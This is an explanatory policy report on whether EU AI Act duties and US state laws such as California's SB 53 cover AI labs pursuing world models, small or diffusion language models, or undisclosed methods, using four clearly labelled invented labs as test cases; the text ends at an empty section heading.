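# Do AI safety rules built around large language models cover labs pursuing other approaches?

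## The companies, the rules and the question

AI safety rules are laws and company policies meant to prevent the most capable AI systems from causing severe harm, such as a large cyberattack or the release of an engineered pathogen. Lawmakers and companies wrote most of them from 2023 onwards, when nearly every leading system was a large language model. Many apply only above a certain amount of computation or company revenue, or only to models that can do a wide range of tasks. The accompanying tests are mostly written questions and computer tasks. Meanwhile, investors have put billions of dollars into startups whose founders think building ever larger language models is the wrong approach, or at least not the only one. The question is whether the rules cover those startups, and whether it matters yet if they do not.

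### Language models, scaling and compute

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), and runs trillions of words and word fragments (tokens) through it. After each batch, the training software changes the parameters slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the tokens that came next. To write, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that processes each token using all the tokens before it. Further training turns the model into a chatbot, or into an agent that carries out tasks by operating other software.

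"Scaling" means making a model bigger and training it on more data with more computation, in the expectation that it will improve. Around 2020 researchers found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as these inputs grow, so before starting a larger training run, a company could forecast roughly how much it would reduce the error. Useful skills, such as writing working code, appear less regularly than the curve suggests, but over several generations, models trained with more computation were usually more capable. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs have passed 10^26 FLOP.

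Regulators adopted training compute as a first filter. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies or a presumption of risk arises, and the main ones lie between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. Their appeal is mostly practical. A developer has to choose the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can calculate the compute in advance and know whether a duty will apply. Afterwards, an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Capability tests lack both advantages because nobody can run them until the model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try.

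*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a study of how developers might avoid such a threshold, gives this ease as the main reason that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (which President Trump revoked in January 2025) relied on compute. A threshold can identify potentially dangerous systems beforehand, "albeit imperfectly", and trigger closer attention from regulators. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also treats the threshold as an initial filter, and compares it with alternatives such as risk estimates, capability evaluations and counts of parameters or data. A model above the threshold therefore warrants a closer look, but may turn out to be harmless.

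The operations that go into a video model can be counted as easily as those that go into a chatbot. The link between compute and capability is less certain, because the evidence for it comes mainly from language models with one general design and broadly similar training. A new design can therefore make a compute threshold wrong in either direction. A method that reached the same skill with a hundredth of the compute would put a capable model below the threshold, while a video model could use enough compute to exceed it without gaining any ability that concerns regulators.

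### Companies with other bets

An alternative-paradigm lab is a company that mainly pursues something other than training ever larger transformer language models. Journalists sometimes use "neolabs" for a wider group of startups. According to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, these startups hope to profit from approaches that big developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic overlooked. They have little in common technically, and the differences matter for regulation.

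Some labs pursuing other approaches have changed what the model predicts. A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. A system can use it to plan by running several possible actions through the model and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. AMI Labs, in Paris, is building world models. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, set it up after 12 years at Meta, and in March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) described this as the largest seed round any European startup had received.

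AMI Labs starts from the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which LeCun introduced in 2022. An encoder compresses a stretch of video into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the list for what comes next. In some versions, the second network also takes a proposed action as input. Training compares the prediction with the encoding of what actually happened. Because it compares encodings rather than images, the model can discard unpredictable detail. IO+ gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs to know a bouncing ball's path but not its exact texture. The output is either a list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader or a plan that other software has made from it, which is why IO+ expects such models to need entirely new evaluation metrics.

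LeCun argues that language models handle sequences of symbols well and are useful, but will not lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). That is a forecast, and AMI Labs has not yet tested it commercially. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in March 2026 that the team needed at least 12 months of fundamental research before any real-world application, which puts the first ones in 2027 at the earliest. He also predicted, in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money, which makes the label a poor basis for a legal duty.

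World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, shows how loose the term "world model" already is. Its models turn text, images and video into three-dimensional scenes. Its first commercial product, Marble, produces worlds that a customer can download and keep, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. A person can look at a Marble scene and judge it, but can't do the same with a JEPA model's internal predictions. A rule whose wording depends on the kind of content a model generates could therefore treat World Labs differently from a company building JEPA models.

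In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares. World Labs (2026) expects the deal to close by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval. The purchase could change whether a rule based on revenue covers World Labs, even if its models stay the same. A research lab with modest sales may fall below the revenue threshold, but AMD takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, so coverage may depend largely on whether the rule counts the parent company's revenue.

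Liquid AI and Inception still build language models, but with different designs. Liquid AI came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and makes models small enough for phones and laptops. One of them, with 1.17 billion parameters, is a hybrid of transformer and convolutional layers, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, so it is not quite right to call the company's designs non-transformer, as people sometimes do. The convolutional layers combine each token only with its near neighbours and so need less computation. In October 2026 the company released LFM3, a family of six models for text, images, video and audio. The main text model has about 1.7 billion parameters and takes up roughly one gigabyte in compressed form, according to ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*. In Liquid AI's own benchmarks it beats a model about five times its size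 at calling external tools, but falls well behind on hard science questions. Anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters), but the licence does not cover commercial use by firms with yearly sales of $10 million or more. Liquid AI's products are already in use, and its *News and Updates* lists a deployment in Mercedes cars in November 2026.

Inception, whose founders come from Stanford, UCLA and Cornell, builds diffusion language models. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and cannot revise a token once it has produced it. A diffusion model starts with a rough version of a whole block of text and improves all of it over several passes, which is faster. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports the company's own figures, in which Mercury 2 produces 1,009 tokens a second and answers in 1.7 seconds, compared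 with 14.4 seconds for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Diffusion refers only to how the model generates text, so the underlying network may still be a transformer. Investors have also put much less money into Inception than into the others; Inception's *The Next Step for dLLMs* announced a $50 million funding round.

A regulator who cares about output can assess either company's models, because they take in text and produce text. A tester can put the same written questions to Mercury 2 as to any chatbot. Such labs might still fall outside a rule because their models can need little training compute and the companies can have little revenue. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If it improves fast enough, models below a compute threshold will acquire abilities that only models above it had when lawmakers set it.

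Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is harder to place because it has told the public almost nothing about its method. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded it in 2024. When the chipmaker NVIDIA invested in July 2026, its announcement mentioned "closely guarded research" and described a company with one product, a safe superintelligence (NVIDIA, 2026). Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) noted that in two years SSI had brought nothing to market and given no public demonstration, yet was worth about $32 billion. Sutskever has said that the work concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions.

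A lab with a new method can still have a lot of compute. Sutskever argues that AI has moved from an era of scale to an era of research, but the deal with NVIDIA should increase SSI's compute about tenfold, and he said of it that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up". SSI could therefore cross a compute threshold. A company in this position is more likely to fall outside a rule because it sells and releases nothing, while many duties apply to products on the market.

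The companies don't stay neatly in their categories either. In December 2025 LeCun and several engineers who have since joined AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, applies the JEPA design to images and language together. A world-model lab that sold something similar would be much closer to the companies the rules were written for. SSI is also rumoured to be working on a language model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that an investor expected a launch within days, and that outside experts thought the model could update its own parameters while reading a document. No launch appears to have followed, and the technical claims are speculation. If they were right, training would have no clear end, and a compute total or pre-release test would not describe the model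 people were using a month later.

### Scope, detection and hazard

Debates about these companies tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

Scope, meaning whether a rule covers a lab, is a legal question that depends on how the rule defines its targets. The EU's AI Act uses the term general-purpose AI model for a model of significant generality that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. American laws and bills use the term frontier developer for a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a broad model that people can adapt to many uses) above a stated compute threshold. A rule with an entity-based trigger applies because of what a company is or spends, whatever the properties of any one model. Safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them, bind a company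 mainly because it chose to write one.

Detection is whether dangerous-capability tests would reveal a danger if there were one. These tests evaluate whether a model could give serious help with a severe harm, or carry it out itself. A JEPA model can't answer a typed question about pathogens because it has no way to take in a question or produce a sentence. The lack of an answer is no evidence of whether the model is safe or dangerous.

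Hazard is whether the system could do serious harm now, which evidence about scope cannot settle. If AMI Labs were shown to fall outside some statute, but its best model could do little more than predict where a ball will land, the gap would do no serious harm today. Equally, the harmlessness of present models does not show that the rules have no gap.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. Detection is fairly easy with a small language model, since the tests already run on it, but perhaps no law requires anyone to run them. A rule based on compute alone might cover SSI, but outsiders would still have nothing to test. Of the three, hazard matters most for urgency, because lawmakers can wait if present systems are harmless. But waiting is sensible only if someone would notice when the systems stopped being harmless, which depends on detection and on whether any rule gives someone a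 reason to look.

### Four invented labs

Companies rarely publish all the figures the rules depend on, so the examples below apply the rules to four invented labs. The labs' numbers are not estimates for AMI Labs, Liquid AI, SSI or anyone else.

| Invented lab | Training | What the model does | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video lab | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Predicts states and actions; no text or image output | $1 billion raised, no revenue |
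| Small-language-model lab | 3 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | Reads and writes text | $20 million revenue |
| Undisclosed-method lab | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Works as a general agent, only inside the company | $1.5 billion spent in three years, no revenue |
| Biology lab | 10^24 FLOP | Outputs genetic sequences | Left open |

The video lab has enough compute to pass the lowest of the thresholds, so whether a rule covers it depends on how that rule treats a model that produces neither words nor pictures. The small-language-model lab's output is clearly text, and the number of parameters and tokens is enough to work out the compute. This case tests whether any of the rules cover a small company with a small model.

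The undisclosed-method lab's training compute falls between the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk and the 10^26 threshold in American laws. Because the lab has no customers, it is a test case for rules that apply when a system is sold or released. It also spends heavily, so an entity-based trigger based on spending could apply to it even where a revenue test would not.

The biology lab belongs to none of the groups of companies above. It makes a biological design model, which is trained on protein or genetic sequences and predicts or proposes new ones. Such a model may or may not be a transformer. The lab is among the four because its model has narrow abilities. Rules that use generality as a criterion are based on the assumption that the dangerous models are the ones that can do many things, and a model that only proposes genetic sequences is the simplest way to check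 that assumption.

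## What European Union law says

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, regardless of which model is used. It also imposes duties on companies that develop models and supply them in the EU, and these are the duties aimed at severe risks. The provider of any general-purpose AI model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

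The duties on models began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that breach them, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that offers a model to European customers has the same duties wherever it is based.

### The definition of a general-purpose model

The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page requires a general-purpose AI model to be general, perform a wide range of tasks and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems. It mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting some parts of its data from others, but only as an example of a training method. It does not mention transformers, language or compute. JEPA models also learn by self-supervision, so a world model's design does not exclude it from the definition.

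The definition gives no measure of generality, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an indicative criterion. A model meets it if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (written text, computer code or speech), images from text or video from text.

The compute threshold comes from an explanatory passage in the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a lot of training data should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For a standard language model, the estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a small model trained on enough data can require more compute than a larger one. For example, a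 model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens is below it.

The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several of its smaller examples, trained by academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

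The Commission singled out language because models that generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because, in its view, no other kind of output brings as wide a range of capabilities. It accepted that image and video models are usually narrower, but included them because they can produce many different things from a text prompt. World-model labs dispute this view of language, and if LeCun is right, some of the most general future models will produce none of the outputs on the Commission's list.

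The Commission allows exceptions both for models that meet the criterion and for models that don't. Most of its examples of excluded models are of models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model trained only to transcribe speech, sharpen images or compose songs meets the criterion, but is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A model for playing chess or video games, or for modelling weather or physical systems, fails the criterion at the same compute because it generates none of the listed outputs. The Commission adds that such a model's narrow abilities also support excluding it. The physical-systems example is the closest to a world model, but it concerns a model with one specific purpose. It doesn't settle whether a world model that can plan for many kinds of robot would count as general-purpose.

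In its examples, the Commission also applies the list of outputs more loosely than the wording suggests. It treats an image sharpener as meeting the criterion because the tool generates images, even though it doesn't generate them from text. On that reading, a world model that produces video from a camera feed and a proposed action might meet the criterion without using text, but a JEPA model that outputs only lists of numbers would not.

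Conversely, a model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. This exception could bring a very efficient language model below 10^23 FLOP, or a world model with unusual outputs, under the Act. The Commission gives no example of such a model, and it declined to list the tasks that would show generality, saying that the models vary too much. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

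### The presumption of systemic risk

A general-purpose model moves into the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider should estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute implies, but it must supply the evidence. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission considers a risky model risky even with safeguards.

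How compute is counted matters to labs looking for more efficient designs. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. It leaves out exploratory experiments that only inform the researchers, and the training of a large "parent" model that a smaller one then learns to imitate. A lab could therefore use a great deal of compute over several years to find a better method, and count only the final run.

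A general-purpose model meets the legal condition for systemic risk through its capabilities, and training compute above a threshold only creates a presumption that it does. Suppose a lab used a new method to train a general-purpose model with 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the result matched the best models in the world. The model would meet the condition, and the stricter duties would apply from that moment. But the Commission reads the law as requiring a provider to notify it only when a model meets the compute threshold or when the provider makes a large modification to a model already classed as having systemic risk. Until the Commission adopts other measures of capability, it would have to find this model itself.

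### Routes for a model below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk whatever its compute. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says designation is for models that may pose such risks without reaching the compute threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* describes the panel as 60 independent experts whose work includes model classification.

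An annex to the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, lists the criteria that the Commission must take into account when deciding whether to designate a model. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. These criteria suit a small, efficient language model or an unusual agent reasonably well. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, so a model too narrow to fit that definition stays outside the stricter class even if someone shows that it is dangerous.

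The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, which updates details of a law without a full new legislative procedure. A lower threshold, or a benchmark not based on compute, would bring in models that use compute more efficiently. Most of the political pressure has been for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own firms, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way to rebut the presumption. In November 2025 the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission's proposed changes to the Act had left an outdated threshold in place (Euronews, 2025).

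LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that the Commission's internal priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. This order favours companies that want a higher threshold over anyone worried about capable models trained with little compute. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably cross the 10^25 threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure, which appears not to have changed by the end of November.

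It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model. As of late November 2026, there seems to be no official announcement or well-sourced news report of a designation, or of an alert from the scientific panel. This is weak evidence that no designation has been made, because one could have received little attention. The rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page require a public, up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but they also protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The panel is also new, and it first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

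### Research and unreleased models

Most duties on models depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Free release can count, as can access through an online interface, a download, a phone app or a copy on a customer's own computers. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

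Article 2 reinforces this with two exemptions, one for AI that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research, and one for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Their limits are unclear enough that the European Commission, in its proposal to amend the Act, acknowledged a need for guidance on how they work in practice, including in the development of medicines, and promised to prioritize it.

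Keeping a model in-house doesn't always exempt a lab from the rules. The Commission's examples of "placing on the market" include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that sold chemical designs and relied on a private model to produce them would probably be a provider. A company that used a private model to decide which people in the EU to hire might be one too. A company that has no product and uses its model only for more AI research fits neither description.

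For a lab that does plan to sell its model, the duties start before release. The Commission considers a model's life to begin when its main training run starts, and expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from then on. Two labs could therefore train identical models on the same day, and one would have to notify the Commission while the other would have no obligations to it, because only the first intends to release its model in Europe.

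### Duties that depend on use

The Act's rules for high-risk AI apply to systems rather than models and have no compute threshold. The Act defines an AI system as one that takes inputs and infers how to generate outputs, including predictions or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". World models fit that description. The rules apply when a company uses the system for a purpose on the Act's list of high-risk uses or as a safety component in a regulated product.

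In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in products apply from 2 August 2028. A lab that pursues another approach and wants to sell to factories or hospitals will therefore have a year or two before these parts of the Act apply.

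Even then, many of the requirements may come from product law. For toys, radio equipment and medical devices, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act mostly leaves it to each sector's legislation to add AI requirements. The amending law also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's high-risk duties where product legislation already protects people equally well, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for the delegated acts setting these limits. Robots are likely to come under the EU's machinery regulation, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amends.

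Product law deals reasonably well with the risk of a robot arm hitting a worker, since the arm's maker has to show that the machine is safe for its intended purpose. It is much less suited to the risk of someone adapting a model for an attack, because it applies to one product at a time and puts duties mainly on the company selling that product. A lab that supplies a world model to ten robot makers may have few duties of its own. If the model isn't general-purpose, the lab doesn't have to give those robot makers the technical information that a language model provider would have to give them.

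### The four labs under the Act

The video lab has no revenue, and it has no duties as a provider as long as it only does research. That could change if it started to license its model to European robot makers. At 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the model has five times the compute in the Commission's criterion, but it fails the part about outputs because it produces states and actions. The lab would probably argue that it is modelling physical systems, as in the example the Commission excludes. A regulator could reply that the same model steers forklifts, sorts parcels and folds laundry, which are distinct tasks. The Act doesn't say how different tasks must be to count as distinct, so the answer is uncertain, though the Commission's emphasis on language favours the lab.

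If the regulator won that argument, the video model would count as general-purpose, but it used only a twentieth of the compute at which systemic risk is presumed. The lab would therefore have to provide documents and a copyright policy, but not run safety tests. If the lab made a modest technical change so that the model could answer questions in words, as VL-JEPA can, the model would meet both halves of the criterion.

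The small-language-model lab is the clearest case. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This formula is for standard transformers, so a different design could change the figure somewhat, but the Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and even a figure 30% lower would be above the 10^23 threshold. The model writes text, so it is presumably general-purpose once the lab offers it in the EU. The lab's annual revenue of $20 million does not exempt it, and the maximum fine of €15 million would take most of that revenue.

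Providers of free and open-source models need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for other developers, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly, and a licence that requires payment for commercial use above a certain scale does not qualify. Liquid AI's licence seems to fail this test because it sets such a limit at $10 million in yearly sales. Even without the exemption, the lab has no duty to test for dangerous capabilities unless its model has systemic risk. The model used less than a fiftieth of the compute at which the law presumes such risk, so it would face stricter duties for being dangerous only if it matched the most advanced models or the Commission designated it.

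The undisclosed-method lab trained its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold for systemic risk, and its general agent can presumably do a wide range of tasks. If the lab intends to sell the agent in Europe, it should have notified the Commission before training began. If it uses the agent only for its own research, it is probably outside the rules for models, and its spending of $1.5 billion is irrelevant because the Act has no entity-based trigger. The wording leaves some doubt, because the definition excludes models used for research "before they are placed on the market", which fits awkwardly with a model that will never reach the market. Even if the model were general-purpose, the lab would not be a provider unless it placed the model on the market.

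This lab would take on the full set of duties once it had a paying customer in the EU, and might also do so if it offered a service that relied on the agent without letting customers use it directly. If a delegated act raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would no longer apply, and the Commission would have to show that the agent matched the most advanced models.

The largest gap concerns the biology lab. Its 10^24 FLOP is well above the first threshold, but its model outputs genetic sequences. The Commission's reason for including language suggests that these don't count as text, because nobody communicates or reasons in DNA. Someone could still argue that a string of letters representing DNA is text, especially since the Commission counts computer code as text. Even if the sequences did count, the lab could say that its model has one narrow purpose, like the transcription model.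 A regulator's best reply would be that predicting the effects of mutations and designing new proteins are different tasks. That is arguable, but a model that does both is still far less versatile than a chatbot.

If the lab is right, the Commission can't designate the model, however much it might help someone to make a pathogen. The rules on systemic risk cover harms including biological incidents (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*), but they apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission couldn't bring the model under them with a delegated act, because it can use one to change the thresholds and criteria for designation but not the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The high-risk rules would apply only if someone put the model to a listed use or built it into a regulated product, and designing sequences in a laboratory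 is unlikely to be either.

### Where the Commission has used its powers

These readings show which labs the Act formally covers, but not whether the Commission would pursue a borderline case. The Commission has limited staff and discretion over designation, and no court has yet ruled on what generality means. The best available evidence is how the Commission has acted since August 2026.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. The first received questions about safety and security, and reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second was more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part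 in informal talks. The second group shows that the Commission will pursue companies well beyond the few largest, at least over paperwork. The Commission has not named the companies in the first group, so they could include a lab working on an alternative to large language models, but nothing indicates that they do.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that regulators should focus on the few providers developing the most capable models. That focus is sensible for a small office, but a lab with an unfamiliar design would probably have to show striking results before the Commission examined whether the definition covered it.

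The Commission would also rely heavily on what such a lab chose to disclose. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, but a secretive lab could reply that it isn't one. The Commission would then have to argue about the lab's legal status before seeing the model.

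## What American laws and bills say

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI models, so the binding American rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois each have such a law. All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tam's *United States* also describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

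These laws set a much higher compute threshold than the EU does. California's law applies only above 10^26 FLOP, which is a thousand times the EU's criterion for a general-purpose model and ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But a company can come under California's law without selling or releasing anything, because the law applies to whoever trains the model.

### California's SB 53

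California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after the bill, came first and took effect in January 2026. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the definitions that determine whether the law covers a company. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or started to.

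The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, according to the California Department of Technology. A model that keeps learning after its release could therefore pass the threshold months later.

A frontier developer with modest revenue has fairly light duties. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report on basics such as the model's intended uses, types of output and any restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the law protects its safety staff if they report certain dangers.

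The heavier duties apply to a large frontier developer, meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those internal risks. The law sets no standard for these practices, and the maximum penalty is $1 million.

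Once AMD owns World Labs, AMD's revenue will count as an affiliate's and put World Labs far above the $500 million threshold. But this will have no effect unless World Labs becomes a frontier developer by training a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, because revenue only determines how many duties a frontier developer has.

California's definition of a foundation model leaves more room for argument. The EU's definition depends on the tasks a model can perform, while California's also depends on the kind of output the developer designed it to produce. The maker of a JEPA model could argue that the model has one kind of output, a predicted state, however many robots use it. A regulator could reply that predicting the states of kitchens, roads and warehouses is general enough. The California statute doesn't list qualifying outputs, as the European Commission does, so it is more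 open to new designs, but how it will apply to them is harder to predict.

SB 53 also limits its definition of catastrophic risk to risks from frontier models. The definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the causes it lists include expert-level help with a biological weapon. If a model trained with 10^24 operations gave someone that help, the harm could be just as great, but it would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, and SB 53 would not require the developer to report it.

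### How California came to cover only the largest models

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

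That describes the invented biology lab almost exactly. On its own, the argument supports a lower threshold or a rule based on what models can do. But Newsom also worried about holding back innovation, and the legislature mostly responded to that worry. It kept the compute threshold and greatly reduced the duties.

According to the committee's analysis, legislators amended SB 53 in 2025 to satisfy its opponents. They removed foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Newsom signed the amended bill, although his objection to SB 1047 also applies to it. SB 53 costs companies much less to comply with than SB 1047 would have, but it does no more about small, specialised models.

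An earlier version also allowed the state's attorney general to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power and instead told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations every year. They had a reasonable case, since the definitions decide which companies face penalties, and elected representatives may want to make that choice themselves. But if a lab matched the best models with a tenth of the compute, California would have to pass another law to cover it.

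### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed to replace the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect in January 2027.

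Under the original wording, a well-funded lab with no customers could have had the full set of duties if it trained a large enough model. Under the amended law it would not, because the law now uses a revenue test. Most of the change was meant to give companies one set of definitions across the two biggest technology states. That helps companies that would otherwise have to comply with two sets, but it also means a second law now misses labs without revenue.

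Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which mainly adds an annual independent compliance audit, starting in 2028, close to the one California had dropped. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared a June 2026 federal draft with the three state laws and found that its definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer largely matched theirs. The three states' definitions must therefore be similar to one another, and a lab that California's law doesn't cover probably won't be covered by the other two.

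### California's review of the definitions

The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and don't seem to be out yet. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, and in August the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which tracks whether agencies have filed their reports, showed no filing from the department.

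The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the department to consider three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers that are "well-resourced". None of these aims refers to compute or revenue. The department could recommend a lower threshold if efficient models had reached the frontier. It could also recommend a test based on spending or funding, since a lab with a billion dollars in the bank is well-resourced even if it has no revenue.

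The criteria for choosing a definition make this less likely. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, while capability tests do badly. Outsiders would struggle to verify any of the candidate measures, including revenue, at a private company. The department must also align its definitions with any that federal law adopts, as far as this fits the purpose of California's law.

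The three terms the department must review don't include "foundation model", on which all three depend. The review could therefore lower the compute threshold to 10^24, and the statute would still not cover a model that its developer designed for one kind of output.

### The FRONTIER Act

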